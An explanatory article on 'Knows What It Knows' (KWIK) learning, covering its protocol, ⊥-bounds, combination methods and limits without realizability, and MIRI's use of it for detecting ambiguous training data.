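# KWIK ("Knows What It Knows") learning and its use in MIRI's alignment agenda

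## What is KWIK learning, and how can a learner avoid every mistake?

KWIK, short for "Knows What It Knows," is a model of machine learning in which a program must never give a wrong answer but may reply "I don't know" a limited number of times. *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) proposed it as a tool for analyzing programs that learn by trial and error. In 2016, four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the safety of advanced AI, took it up because they wanted AI systems that notice when their training has left a case undecided and then ask a human. KWIK gave them a precedent supported by mathematical proofs.

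The vocabulary comes from supervised learning, where a program sees inputs with their correct outputs, called labels, and has to find a rule that also works on new inputs. The learner's designers fix a set of candidate rules, called the hypothesis class and written H. Each candidate is a hypothesis, and the hypotheses that agree with every label seen so far make up the version space. Most KWIK results assume realizability, which means that the true rule is in H. Li and colleagues left the case where it is not as an open problem.

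Most learners have to answer every time. *The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification* (Balsubramani, 2015) illustrates why a learner might abstain instead, using the example of a general practitioner who sees odd symptoms and can either risk a diagnosis or refer the patient to a specialist. The referral takes time and money, but a wrong diagnosis can be far worse. In the KWIK literature, the equivalent of the referral is answering "I don't know," written ⊥.

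### Exploration and the known/unknown split

KWIK grew out of reinforcement learning, in which an agent acts, moves from state to state and collects rewards. The standard setting is the Markov decision process (MDP), where the probability of each next state depends only on the present state and the action. An agent that doesn't initially know these probabilities has to divide its time between exploring and exploiting what it has found. *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (Kearns and Singh, 2002) gave the first algorithm that provably does this well in a number of steps polynomial in the size of the problem. At each stage, the agent explicitly decides whether to explore or exploit.

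The R-max algorithm (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 2002) removes that decision. The agent keeps a table with an entry for every action in every state and marks each entry known or unknown. For known entries, it uses the frequencies it has observed. For unknown ones, it assumes that the action earns the largest possible reward (hence the name). It then computes the best plan under the resulting model and follows it. If the plan stays among known entries, the model is accurate there and the plan is close to optimal in the real world too. If the plan reaches unknown entries, the agent collects data about them, and after enough visits they become known. Since the table has a finite number of entries, the agent cannot keep reaching unknown ones forever.

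Li and colleagues saw that this argument requires only two things of the part of the agent that makes the estimates. The estimates it treats as known must be accurate, and it must eventually stop treating things as unknown. The KWIK definition states these two properties, and any learner that has them can replace the table.

Their paper shows what goes wrong without them in a small navigation problem. An agent repeatedly travels from a start to a goal by one of three paths. Each stretch of road has a vector of three numbers that the agent can see, and the cost of crossing it is the dot product of that vector and a hidden weight vector **w**. The true weights are [1, 2, 0], so the top path costs 12, the middle path 13, and the bottom path more than either.

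Suppose the agent first takes the middle path. It learns that a stretch with vector [1, 1, 1] costs 3 and that one with [1, 0, 0] costs 1. Ordinary regression looks for weights that fit these data, and [1, 1, 1] fits them perfectly. Under those weights, the middle path still costs 13 and the other two look more expensive. So the agent takes the middle path on every later trip and never gathers the observation that would correct the weights.

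A KWIK learner works out which costs the data settle and which they leave open. The bottom path has a stretch with vector [0, 1, 1]. The agent has never crossed it, but

[0, 1, 1] = [1, 1, 1] − [1, 0, 0],

so its cost must be 3 − 1 = 2, whatever **w** is. That is enough to rank the bottom path below the middle one without a visit. The top path contains the vector [0, 0, 1], and no combination of the two observed vectors produces it. Its cost could be anything. The agent provisionally sets it to zero, the most favorable value, much as R-max would, and this makes the top path worth trying. On the second trip it observes that the cost really is zero. Now it has three independent vectors and can solve for all three weights: the first is 1, the third is 0, and the second is 3 − 1 − 0 = 2. In general, with vectors of length *d*, each bad trip adds an independent vector and there can be at most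 *d* of those, so the agent takes a suboptimal path at most *d* times.

### The protocol

The formal definition describes a run between a learner and an environment. Both are given the hypothesis class H, an accuracy ε and a failure probability δ. The run goes as follows.

1. The environment picks the true rule *h\** from H. The learner does not see it.
2. The environment picks an input *x* and shows it to the learner.
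3. The learner outputs either a prediction or ⊥.
4. A prediction must lie within ε of the true value *h\**(*x*). A single one that does not makes the whole run a failure. The learner sees no label after a prediction.
5. After ⊥ the learner does see the label, or a noisy observation of it.
6. The environment picks the next input, and steps 3 to 5 repeat for as long as the run lasts.

An algorithm KWIK-learns H if the probability of a failed run is at most δ and the number of ⊥s over a run never exceeds some number B(ε, δ), called the KWIK bound. Ideally, B grows only polynomially in 1/ε, 1/δ and the parameters that describe H. If the outputs are categories such as "fight" and "no fight," a prediction is either right or wrong, so ε isn't needed.

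The environment chooses the rule and the inputs adversarially, so the guarantee has to hold for every rule in H and every order of inputs, including the order an opponent would choose after watching the learner. Two older models are useful for comparison: the PAC ("probably approximately correct") model, which Leslie Valiant proposed in 1984, and the mistake-bound model, which dates to Littlestone's *Learning Quickly When Irrelevant Attributes Abound* (1988).

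| Model | Source of inputs | When the learner sees labels | What the guarantee limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAC | one fixed distribution | in a training phase at the start | errors after training |
| Mistake-bound | an adversary | after it answers | total number of mistakes |
| KWIK | an adversary | only after ⊥ | total number of ⊥s, with no mistakes allowed |

The PAC model's assumption of a fixed distribution is reasonable for a task like sorting mail, but it fails when the learner's own behavior determines what it sees next. The agent on the middle path collects data only from that path. A PAC guarantee based on those data covers further trips along the same path, but it no longer applies once the agent uses what it has learned to go somewhere else. A KWIK bound holds for every sequence of inputs, including any that the agent's own choices produce.

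The mistake-bound model also handles arbitrary inputs and keeps the total number of mistakes small, but the last mistake can come at any time, and the learner cannot tell its wrong answers from its right ones when it gives them. KWIK is strictly more demanding. Any KWIK learner becomes a mistake-bound learner with at most B mistakes if it guesses wherever it would have answered ⊥. The conversion does not work in reverse, because some classes that are easy in the mistake-bound model need exponentially many ⊥s in KWIK. *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (2025) places online learning without abstentions at one end of a range and KWIK, which allows no misclassifications, at the other, with models that allow some of both in between.

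### Ruling out hypotheses

If H is finite and the labels contain no noise, a learner can avoid every mistake by using a simple method called the enumeration algorithm. The learner keeps a version space, which starts as all of H. For each input, it computes what every remaining hypothesis predicts. If they all agree, it outputs their shared prediction. If any two disagree, it outputs ⊥, receives the label and deletes every hypothesis that predicted a different label.

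The proof has two parts. First, the learner is never wrong. The true rule is in H by realizability and never conflicts with a label, so it always survives. When all the survivors agree, the true rule is among them, so their answer is correct. Second, the learner outputs ⊥ at most |H| − 1 times. It does so only when two survivors disagree, and at most one of the two can be right, so the label removes at least one hypothesis. The version space starts with |H| members and always keeps the true rule, so at most |H| − 1 hypotheses can be removed.

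The learner loses nothing by not seeing labels after its predictions. It predicts only when all the surviving hypotheses agree, so a correct label would eliminate none of them. Balsubramani points out that ⊥ amounts to a request for a label, and that the same algorithm appeared independently in active learning, where the learner chooses which labels to ask for.

Li and colleagues illustrate the method with a bar. One of the regulars is an instigator, who starts a fight unless another regular, the peacemaker, is also there. The owner sees who has come in and wants to predict whether there will be a fight, but doesn't know at first who either person is. With ten regulars there are 10 × 9 = 90 ways to assign the two roles, so H has 90 members and the owner needs to say "I don't know" at most 89 times. The owner could instead memorize the outcome for every possible group of customers. That also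 avoids all mistakes, but the owner may have to say "I don't know" once for each of the 2¹⁰ = 1,024 groups.

Call the regulars A to J and suppose that A, B, C, D and E come on the first evening. A fight follows if the instigator is among these five and the peacemaker is among the other five, which is true of 5 × 5 = 25 of the 90 assignments. The other 65 predict peace, so the owner says ⊥. A fight breaks out, which rules out those 65. The owner still cannot name the instigator or the peacemaker but can already answer some questions with certainty. If only F to J come, there will be no fight, because the instigator is not one of them. There will also be no fight if all ten come, because the peacemaker will be there. If only A and F come, four of the remaining 25 assignments predict a fight and 21 do not, so the owner has to say ⊥ again.

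So 89 is a loose upper bound here. The proof guarantees only that each ⊥ rules out at least one hypothesis, but the outcome of the first doubtful evening rules out at least nine assignments, whichever group turns up.

A program that stores the whole version space can run out of memory long before it has used its allowed ⊥s, since H may be exponentially large or infinite. Sometimes the structure of the problem makes the list unnecessary. Suppose the unknown is a point in the plane, the input is another point, and the label is the distance between them. There are infinitely many hypotheses, yet three ⊥s are enough. The first label places the unknown point on a circle around the first input. The second gives another circle, which normally meets the first at two points. A third label, for an input off the line through the first two inputs, shows which of the two is correct. Before then, the learner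 can already answer correctly for any input on that line, because both candidates are equally far from that input.

The navigation learner works the same way. Its hypotheses are all the possible weight vectors of length *d*, but it never lists them. It stores the independent vectors seen so far with their costs, checks whether a new vector is a linear combination of them, and answers if it is. Its KWIK bound is *d*.

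### Learning from noisy labels

All of this relied on a single label being enough to rule out a hypothesis. When observations are noisy, the learner has to average multiple observations instead.

The simplest case is a biased coin. The learner must state the probability *p* of heads to within ε. (It need not predict the individual tosses.) If it could observe *p* directly, one ⊥ would do. Instead each ⊥ buys one toss. The learner therefore outputs ⊥ for the first T rounds, takes the fraction of heads, and gives that fraction as its answer from then on. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far an average of independent trials strays from its expected value, shows that

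T ≥ (1/2ε²) ln(2/δ)

tosses suffice for an estimate within ε with probability at least 1 − δ. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05 that is 50 × ln 40, or about 185 tosses. Precision is the expensive part: halving ε to 0.05 raises the figure to 738, while a tenfold cut in the failure probability, to 0.005, raises it only to 300. The promise has also become weaker than enumeration's. A noiseless learner is never wrong, whereas the coin learner may, with probability δ, get an unrepresentative run of tosses and then repeat a bad estimate indefinitely, with no label to correct it.

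Noise increases the number of ⊥s more when the rule is linear. The 2008 paper gives a KWIK bound of Õ(*d*³/ε⁴), where the tilde hides logarithmic factors, for an algorithm by Strehl and Littman. The algorithm fits weights by least squares and answers only if enough earlier samples lie near the new input and those samples are suitable for a least-squares estimate. For *d* = 10 and ε = 0.1, the bound comes to ten million ⊥s, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, while the noiseless learner needed ten.

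Balsubramani's survey still gives that figure for adversaries that react to the learner. For an "oblivious" adversary, one that does not adapt its inputs to the learner's behavior, it gives a much better bound of order *d*/ε² (1,000 in the same example). Dekel, Gentile and Sridharan (2012), in *Selective Sampling and Active Learning from Single and Multiple Teachers*, do allow a reacting adversary, and their number of label requests grows as *d*²/ε², or 10,000 here. They call the older bound "significantly inferior," but the two are not quite comparable. Their learner has to name the likelier of two labels, not state the probability to within ε. With high probability, it names the right one whenever it does not ask. But it also asks about inputs very close to the boundary between the labels, and the bound simply adds the number of such inputs to the total, so an adversary could keep the requests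 coming by continuing to send them. The bound also includes a factor that grows slowly with the length of the run. A KWIK bound allows neither endless requests nor growth with the length of the run.

A KWIK learner can also be built with Bayesian methods. *Concentration and Confidence for Discrete Bayesian Sequence Predictors* (2013) assumes that the data come from one of a countable set of probability models, and derives limits on the predictor's error that a program can compute from the observations alone. A KWIK learner needs limits like these to decide whether to answer or output ⊥. The paper uses them to obtain what it describes as a state-of-the-art KWIK bound.

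### Building larger learners from small ones

A coin or a single linear rule is much simpler than a world in which an agent can act. But KWIK learners can be combined to handle more complex problems, and their bounds can be combined too.

One way is the union algorithm, for a learner that does not know which of *k* hypothesis classes contains the true rule. It runs one KWIK learner for each class. If any of them outputs ⊥, or if two give different answers, the combined learner outputs ⊥, obtains the label and permanently discards every learner that gave a wrong answer. Suppose that one learner assumes that the label is the distance |*x* − *c*| to an unknown number *c*, and another assumes that it lies on a straight line. The inputs 2 and 8 have labels 2 and 4. The first learner deduces that *c* = 4, and the second finds a line with slope 1/3. The first then predicts 3 for the input 1, and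 the second predicts 5/3. Because they disagree, the combined learner outputs ⊥. The label turns out to be 3, so it discards the straight-line learner.

The combined learner outputs ⊥ only when a component does or when components disagree, and each disagreement removes at least one component. The total number of ⊥s is therefore at most the sum of the components' bounds plus *k* − 1. (The statement in the 2008 paper has 1 − *k*, but its proof gives *k* − 1. If each component's class contains only one rule, the algorithm reduces to enumeration and the bound to |H| − 1.) When labels are noisy, one answer that looks wrong is weak evidence against a component, so a variant of the algorithm keeps a running total of each component's squared error on the inputs where two components disagree. After enough such inputs, it drops whichever of the two has the larger total.

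The second method, input partition, leads back to reinforcement learning. The inputs fall into *k* separate groups, each with its own learner. The learners' bounds add up. Their chances of failure also add up, so each learner has to work to a stricter failure probability, δ/*k*.

An MDP with *n* states and *m* actions has *n*²*m* transition probabilities, one for each combination of state, action and next state. Each can be learned as the bias of a coin. Using input partition to combine one coin learner per probability gives a KWIK bound of order (*n*²*m*/ε²) ln(*nm*/δ). With ten states and four actions there are 400 coins. To keep the overall failure probability at 0.05, each coin learner's failure probability must be at most 0.05/400, which raises the number of tosses it needs from 185 to 485 and brings the total to 194,000 ⊥s. An actual agent would need fewer steps, because each move tosses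 ten coins at once, one for each state it might land in. Li and colleagues remark that E³ (Kearns and Singh's algorithm) and R-max use exactly this construction. An entry in the R-max table is "unknown" for as long as its coin learners would output ⊥.

In many problems, a state is a list of separate features, and each feature depends on only a few of the others, though the agent may not know which. Li and colleagues handle this case by combining the same parts in four layers, with one addition. At the bottom, coin learners estimate the probabilities. Input partition assigns a separate coin learner to each situation, and a third rule, the cross-product, joins the predictions for the separate features into one. At the top, a noisy union treats every possible pattern of dependence as a rival hypothesis class and eliminates the wrong ones as evidence accumulates.

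## What does the guarantee cost, and what if the true rule is not among the hypotheses?

A KWIK learner outputs ⊥ at most *d* times when learning a noiseless linear rule with *d* weights. Some rules that look even simpler require far more ⊥s. Suppose every input is a string of 20 bits, and the correct label is "no" for every string except one. H then contains one hypothesis for each string that might be the exception, 2²⁰ in all. A mistake-bound learner can answer "no" until it is wrong, which reveals the exception, so it makes at most one mistake. A KWIK learner isn't allowed that mistake. It has to output ⊥ on each new string that could be the exception, and an adversary can show it 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 ordinary strings before only one candidate is left. In *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions*, Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum (2010) use this class to argue that KWIK, however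 useful as an idea, can handle very few problems effectively.

Li and colleagues had already given a similar example using conjunctions, which are rules such as "yes if features 2, 5 and 7 are all present." With *n* features, a mistake-bound learner that guesses "no" whenever it is unsure makes at most *n* + 1 mistakes, while a KWIK learner may need at least a constant times 2^(*n*/2) ⊥s. For 100 features, that is at most 101 mistakes compared with on the order of 10¹⁵ ⊥s. In the bit-string example, the learner needs so many ⊥s because each "no" eliminates only one hypothesis out of a million.

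### Allowing a few mistakes

Enumeration outputs ⊥ even when 9,999 hypotheses predict "yes" and one predicts "no." If the label turns out to be "yes," the learner eliminates only one hypothesis. For some classes, an adversary can make this happen at every ⊥. Threshold rules, which predict "yes" up to some number and "no" above it, are one such class, so the bound of |H| − 1 is exact for these rules.

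Sayedi and colleagues let the learner make up to *k* mistakes so that it outputs ⊥ less often. Their learner counts how many of the remaining hypotheses predict each label. It answers with the majority if the minority is small and outputs ⊥ otherwise.

Suppose |H| = 10,000, *k* = 1, and the cutoff is √|H| = 100. The learner outputs ⊥ when at least 100 hypotheses are in the minority. The label then eliminates at least 100 hypotheses, whichever side it contradicts, so there can be at most 100 ⊥s before the first mistake. If the learner makes a mistake, the true rule was in the minority, which had fewer than 100 members. The learner then switches to enumeration and needs fewer than 100 further ⊥s. The total is below 200, compared with 9,999 when no mistakes are allowed.

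Adjusting the cutoff as the version space shrinks reduces this to √(2|H|), or about 141. The improvement comes from an old puzzle about finding the highest floor of a building from which an egg survives a fall. A person with one egg has to start at the first floor and go up a floor at a time, because the first break ends the experiment. A second egg makes it safe to skip floors. When the first egg breaks, the second only has to cover the floors skipped since the last safe drop. For a building of 100 floors, 14 drops are enough, with the first from floor 14 and the next from floor 27. The spare egg corresponds to the permitted mistake. With *k* mistakes (and so *k* + 1 eggs), the bound on ⊥s is

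(*k* + 1) |H|^(1/(*k* + 1)),

which for two mistakes and 10,000 hypotheses is about 65.

Unlike a KWIK learner, this learner sees the correct label after every round, and it depends on those labels. If labels came only after ⊥, the learner that always answers "no" in the bit-string problem would never receive a correction and would repeat its one mistake every time the exceptional string came up.

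Counting hypotheses is also impractical when H is exponentially large, so Sayedi and colleagues give fast algorithms for two classes. One is linear separators with a margin, where random sampling estimates the sizes of the two sides. The other is monotone disjunctions, rules that predict "yes" if at least one relevant feature is present. The learner sorts the *n* features into relevant, irrelevant and undecided. It answers "yes" if the input has a feature known to be relevant, and "no" if all the input's features are known to be irrelevant. Otherwise, if the input has exactly one undecided feature, the learner outputs ⊥, and the label shows whether that feature is relevant. If the input has two or more, the learner guesses "yes." A wrong guess shows that all of them are irrelevant, so each mistake settles at least two features. The learner therefore makes M ≤ *n*/2 mistakes and outputs at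 most *n* − 2M ⊥s. The standard mistake-bound learner may make *n* mistakes, so this one does better whenever a ⊥ is preferable to a mistake.

### What determines the bound for a class

In 2008 Li and colleagues posed the open problem of whether a hypothesis class has some "dimension" from which its KWIK bound follows. In the mistake-bound model, that dimension is Littlestone's dimension, which equals the smallest number of mistakes that a deterministic learner can guarantee. Zhang and Chaudhuri (2016), in *The Extended Littlestone's Dimension for Learning with Mistakes and Abstentions*, generalize it to learners that may also output ⊥. This answers the 2008 problem for yes/no labels without noise, though they do not present it as an answer.

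When the learner may make no mistakes, their dimension is the length of the longest sequence of labeled inputs in which every input is still in dispute when it arrives. For a version space V with more than one member, it satisfies

D(V) = 1 + max over disputed inputs *x* and labels *y* of D(V after seeing *y* for *x*),

and it is zero once a single hypothesis remains. Littlestone's dimension has the same form, except that it takes the minimum over the two labels. To force a mistake, the adversary has to contradict whatever the learner guesses, so both labels must leave room for more mistakes. To force a ⊥, one such label is enough. In the bit-string problem, a "yes" ends the matter immediately, while "no" can continue for 1,048,575 rounds. The minimum gives a dimension of 1 and the maximum gives 1,048,575.

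With no mistakes allowed, Zhang and Chaudhuri's optimal algorithm is simply enumeration. No deterministic learner that avoids all mistakes can have a better worst case, so the exponential cost cannot be blamed on a crude algorithm. Their analysis also tightens the bounds for learners that may err. The number of ⊥s and mistakes together is at most the largest *t* for which the sum of the binomial coefficients C(*t*, 0) to C(*t*, *k* + 1) does not exceed |H|, and for threshold rules this is exact. For 10,000 hypotheses the two sets of bounds are:

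| Mistakes allowed | ⊥s (Sayedi and colleagues) | ⊥s and mistakes together (Zhang and Chaudhuri) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9,999 | 9,999 |
| 1 | about 141 | 140 |
| 2 | about 65 | 39 |
| 3 | 40 | 22 |

The trade between mistakes and ⊥s is sometimes more abrupt. Suppose there are infinitely many possible inputs and the label is "no" for all but at most five of them. A learner allowed five mistakes never needs to output ⊥, but one allowed only four may need to output it infinitely many times.

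The extended dimension does not cover noise or numerical outputs, so it does not apply to the coin learners and noisy regressions that KWIK uses in reinforcement learning.

### When the true rule is missing

All these bounds assume realizability. Suppose instead that H has two rules for whether a bridge will hold a truck, one with a limit of 3 tons and the other with a limit of 5, but the true limit is 4. When a 4-ton truck arrives, the rules disagree, so the learner outputs ⊥. The label is "holds," which eliminates the 3-ton rule. Then a 5-ton truck arrives. The only surviving rule predicts that the bridge will hold, so the learner answers "holds," and it is wrong. If the true limit were 2 tons, the learner could be wrong without ever having output ⊥, because both rules would predict that the bridge will hold a 3-ton truck.

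A KWIK learner sees no label after a prediction, so it gets no chance to notice a mistake. If the true rule is outside H, Li and colleagues' definition still limits the number of ⊥s but no longer requires accurate predictions. They point out that an empty version space would reveal the problem. With yes/no labels, however, enumeration never empties the version space, because it asks for a label only when the surviving hypotheses disagree, and at least one of them predicted whichever label it receives. Numerical labels can empty it. In the problem of locating a point from its distances, for example, a third circle that misses both remaining candidates would show that no hypothesis fits.

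Balsubramani remarks that the ban on errors does not even make sense when the true rule is outside the class, and that the definition has to be relaxed. One option is to assume that the truth agrees with some hypothesis in H except on at most *l* inputs. Zhang and Chaudhuri show that this is expensive even if H has a single member. Any new input might be one of the exceptions, so against a learner that may make fewer than *l* mistakes, an adversary can force as many ⊥s as it likes. Randomizing the answers does not help. A learner that accepts at least *l* mistakes does get a finite bound for a finite class, but a much higher one than before. With 10,000 hypotheses, two permitted mistakes and one exception, their limit on ⊥s and mistakes together is about 815, up from 39 with no exceptions. (These learners, too, see every label.)

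For learners that output numbers, it is more natural to let the truth lie some distance from the class. Szita and Szepesvári (2011) do this in *Agnostic KWIK learning and efficient approximate reinforcement learning* by allowing a nonzero approximation error. ("Agnostic" is learning theory's usual term for settings that do not assume realizability.) In reinforcement learning, an agent built around an ordinary KWIK model learner will, with high probability, take at most a polynomial number of suboptimal actions (*Exploring compact reinforcement-learning representations with linear regression*, 2012). Szita and Szepesvári prove that an efficient learner under their definition still yields an efficient reinforcement learning algorithm, but they also find that learning can be substantially slower than in the standard framework, even on simple problems.

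Small approximation errors can add up when a learner combines observations. The navigation learner from the previous section worked out the cost of [0, 1, 1] by subtracting one observed cost from another. If every true cost may differ from the linear rule by up to D, the two observed costs and the new one can each be off by D, so the prediction can be off by up to 3D. The error can be larger for other combinations. If the learner has seen [1, 0, 0] and [1, 0.1, 0], it has to predict the cost of [0, 1, 0] by subtracting ten times the first cost from ten times the second, and the prediction can be off by up to 21D. So it is no longer safe to answer whenever the new vector is a combination of old ones, and *d* independent observations may not be enough.

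Some methods for random data address this problem by keeping more hypotheses. Balsubramani describes a relaxed unanimity test that keeps every hypothesis with a low error on the training data, even if a label has contradicted it, and answers only when all of them agree. Under a condition on the data, its error rate on the inputs it answers is, with high probability, no higher than that of the best hypothesis in H on the same inputs. This guarantee is weaker than never being wrong, and is of little use if the best hypothesis is bad. *Efficient Active Learning with Abstention* (2022) also keeps a larger set, to avoid discarding the closest approximation to the truth. Its guarantee holds only if the gap between the class and the truth is no larger than the accuracy the user wants, and the user would somehow have to know this in advance.

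### Unanimity in practice

Experiments can help show whether a learner that demands unanimity is useful when its assumptions are only roughly true. In *Unanimous Prediction for 100% Precision with Application to Learning Semantic Mappings*, Khani, Rinard and Liang (2016) tested one on semantic parsing, which here means translating English questions into formal database queries. Their system trains on a fixed set of examples and answers a new question only if all models consistent with those examples give the same output.

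In their model, each word contributes a fixed collection of symbols to the query, and the system is not told which word contributes what. Suppose the training data contain "cities in Iowa," "cities in Ohio" and "area of Iowa." The system can translate "area of Ohio" with the same arithmetic the navigation learner uses. It takes the query for "cities in Ohio," subtracts the one for "cities in Iowa" and adds the one for "area of Iowa," without determining what "of" or "in" means.

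By comparing just two models, the system can tell with probability one whether all of the infinitely many consistent models agree on a question. If the models may use fractional counts, the consistent ones form a convex region in a high-dimensional space. The system picks one model inside the region and draws a second at random from a small ball around it. If the consistent models disagree about the question, those that give the same output as the first model lie on a slice of the region with at least one fewer dimension, and the second model lands on that slice with probability zero.

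The main test used GeoQuery, a standard set of 880 questions about US geography, 600 for training and 280 for testing. Every answer the system gave was correct (100% precision). It recovered the right symbols for 70% of the test questions and the complete query for 59%. The best ordinary parser at the time reached 91.1% on both precision and recall but could not guarantee any individual answer. Khani and colleagues suggest using their system as a first filter and having humans handle the questions it declines.

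Khani and colleagues acknowledge that their modeling assumptions are false for this dataset, which makes the perfect precision encouraging. But 59% of 280 is only about 165 complete queries, and a system with a true error rate of 1% would get through that many without an error about one time in five. They also tailored the model to the dataset. Because "largest" means different things for rivers and cities, they used pairs of adjacent words as the basic units. They also removed every training example that the model could not fit exactly, because it might be noise. Such examples could equally be evidence that the true rule is outside the class.

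### Weaker adversaries and priced abstentions

Another way to reduce the number of ⊥s is to assume that the inputs are independent draws from one fixed distribution, rather than chosen by an adversary. The unanimity rule then does much better on finite classes. A bound that Balsubramani takes from El-Yaniv and Wiener implies that, with 95% confidence, a learner with 10,000 hypotheses and 100,000 labeled examples will abstain on at most 7% of new inputs.

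Random inputs do not always stop the learner from abstaining when H is infinite. In a counterexample from the same work, the positive examples lie along one arc in the plane and the negative ones along another, and H consists of all straight lines. Many lines separate the arcs, so the problem is realizable. But after any finite number of examples, some consistent line cuts off a sliver of arc between two neighboring training points, so the learner abstains on new inputs with probability one.

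If the bridge's limit can be any real number, an unrestricted adversary can always send a truck whose weight falls between the heaviest known to be safe and the lightest known to be unsafe, so there is no finite bound on the learner's ⊥s and mistakes. *Distributionally-Constrained Adversaries in Online Learning* (2025) studies a middle ground between fixed distributions and unrestricted adversaries, where the adversary must draw its inputs from a restricted family of distributions. It characterizes which families make learning possible. For linear classifiers, one learner works for all of these families without knowing in advance which one it faces. These results concern online learning in general and do not provide KWIK's guarantee against mistakes.

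*Online Learning with Abstentions* (Cortes, DeSalvo and colleagues, 2017) sets no limit on mistakes or abstentions. Instead, each mistake incurs a loss of up to 1, and each abstention incurs a fixed loss *c*, typically smaller. The paper compares the learner's total loss with that of the best of K given rules for when to predict and when to abstain. Even against an adversary, the expected difference after T rounds is at most √(2(*c*² + 1) T ln K). With 100 rules, *c* = 0.2 and 10,000 rounds, this is about 310, or 0.03 per round. Unlike in KWIK, abstaining adds to the learner's loss and does not reveal the label.

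## Why did MIRI turn to KWIK, and what did it want changed?

Most ways to reduce the number of ⊥s let the learner make some mistakes, but MIRI's researchers were thinking about AI systems for which one mistake might be too many. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) sets out eight research topics on how to keep learning systems aligned with their operators' interests as the systems become more capable. Some concern giving a system the right goal, and others concern limiting the damage if the goal is slightly wrong, for instance by discouraging side effects. The first topic, inductive ambiguity identification, is about training a system to notice when its training data leave a case undecided and to ask a human about it.

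MIRI planned to divide its time between its 2014 research agenda, on the theory of reasoning and decision-making, and the new one, which Jessica Taylor led (MIRI, 2016). A comment on *MIRI Update and Fundraising Case* describes the new agenda as a response to a fairly pessimistic scenario, in which artificial general intelligence arrives soon and is not much more principled than the deep learning of the time.

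### Neglected dimensions

The problem is older than the 2016 agenda. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) asked how to identify the dimensions that a set of training data neglects. *The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) explained why this matters for a system that has to learn what people value. Suppose its programmers show it happy people, labeled good, and people suffering pointlessly, labeled bad. The simplest rule that fits may be that human-shaped things that look happy are valuable, and a powerful system might then build large numbers of animatronic figures that imitate happiness. It hadn't occurred to the programmers to label such figures as bad.

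Soares wanted the system to find the gap and ask about it, but he saw that the data also leave open whether wind or altitude matters. A system might spend weeks asking about wind patterns and elevation before it asks whether the figures need brains, and by then the programmers may have long since lost interest.

KWIK does not solve this problem. A KWIK bound counts every ⊥ equally, whether the question is about brains or breezes, and the learner asks whenever its hypotheses disagree about an input. The guarantee holds however many trivial questions the learner asks, but only if someone keeps answering them. Soares suggests that a system with a good enough model of its operators could work out that they care more about brains. The hard part would be getting it to use that knowledge correctly.

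### The tank parable

Taylor and colleagues introduce the problem with an old parable. The US Army trains a neural network to tell Soviet tanks from American ones, and the network does so well with so little data that the researchers become suspicious. All the pictures of Soviet tanks were taken on a sunny day and all those of American tanks on a cloudy one, so the network has learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones.

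Soares tells the story differently, with pictures of woods that may or may not hide a tank, but both versions cite the same 1992 article by Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus. Neither paper presents it as more than a parable. Taylor and colleagues add a similar story that they heard from the computer scientist Tom Dietterich about his own laboratory, where a classifier learned to distinguish types of bugs on microscope slides with remarkable accuracy. The lab had prepared the slides for different types on different days, and the classifier was telling them apart by the size of the bubbles.

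A KWIK learner given the tank pictures could start with two hypotheses, one that the label depends on the type of tank and one that it depends on brightness. Both fit all the training data. They also give the same label to any new picture of a Soviet tank in sunshine or an American tank under cloud, so the learner outputs that label. For a bright picture of an American tank, the first hypothesis predicts "American" and the second "Soviet," so the learner outputs ⊥. A human then labels the picture "American," which eliminates the brightness hypothesis. With only one hypothesis left, the learner never outputs ⊥ again.

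The example works because someone has already put both hypotheses into H. If H contained only the brightness rule, the learner would have answered "Soviet" without asking. If H contained every rule that a neural network could compute from the pixels, a huge number of them would fit the training pictures. The learner might then ask many questions about exactly how bright a picture has to be before it asked one that showed brightness to be irrelevant.

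### KWIK as a precedent and as a method

The agenda uses KWIK in two ways, the first of which is as a precedent. Taylor and colleagues want guarantees of the form "After a certain period, the system makes zero significant mistakes." They acknowledge that this may seem extreme by the usual standards of machine learning, and cite KWIK as one framework that offers something like it.

The match isn't exact. KWIK forbids mistakes from the start, not just after a certain period, but there is no date after which the learner stops asking. If a new kind of input first appears in the tenth year, the learner outputs ⊥ then, and a human still has to be there to answer.

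The agenda also discusses KWIK as a method for finding ambiguities and compares it with three others. A Bayesian classifier keeps a probability distribution over its parameters. If one of those parameters represents how much light levels matter, the classifier will be uncertain about a bright American tank, as it should be. But Taylor and colleagues consider it difficult in practice to give the classifier the right variables and to update the distribution efficiently. Ordinary neural networks do not keep such a distribution and are notoriously overconfident.

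Active learning comes closer. An active learner keeps a set of plausible hypotheses and looks for examples that would rule some of them out, so it might pick a sunny picture of an American tank from a large unlabeled collection and ask about it. Guarantees for active learning usually require either a very simple hypothesis class or i.i.d. data (independent draws from one fixed distribution). Taylor and colleagues imagine that the Soviets learn about the classifier and start disguising their tanks as American ones. The new pictures then come from a different distribution, so guarantees that rely on i.i.d. data no longer hold. Taylor and colleagues mention work by Dekel, Gentile and Sridharan that drops the i.i.d. assumption, but they did not see how to apply it to this problem.

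Conformal prediction outputs a set of labels instead of a single one, and the set contains the correct label at a chosen rate, such as 95%. An ambiguous picture would usually get the set "American or Soviet." The method requires an assumption only slightly weaker than i.i.d. data. It also permits a steady rate of errors. At 95%, about 500 of the sets for 10,000 pictures would omit the correct label. Even one such error could be highly undesirable in the systems that Taylor and colleagues have in mind.

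KWIK avoids both the i.i.d. assumption and the steady errors, but its guarantee depends on realizability. Efficient KWIK algorithms also exist only for simple classes, such as small finite sets and linear rules with few dimensions. *Reliable prediction*, an article on Arbital, a website that hosted explanations of alignment problems, notes how hard it is to prove that anything more complicated is KWIK-learnable.

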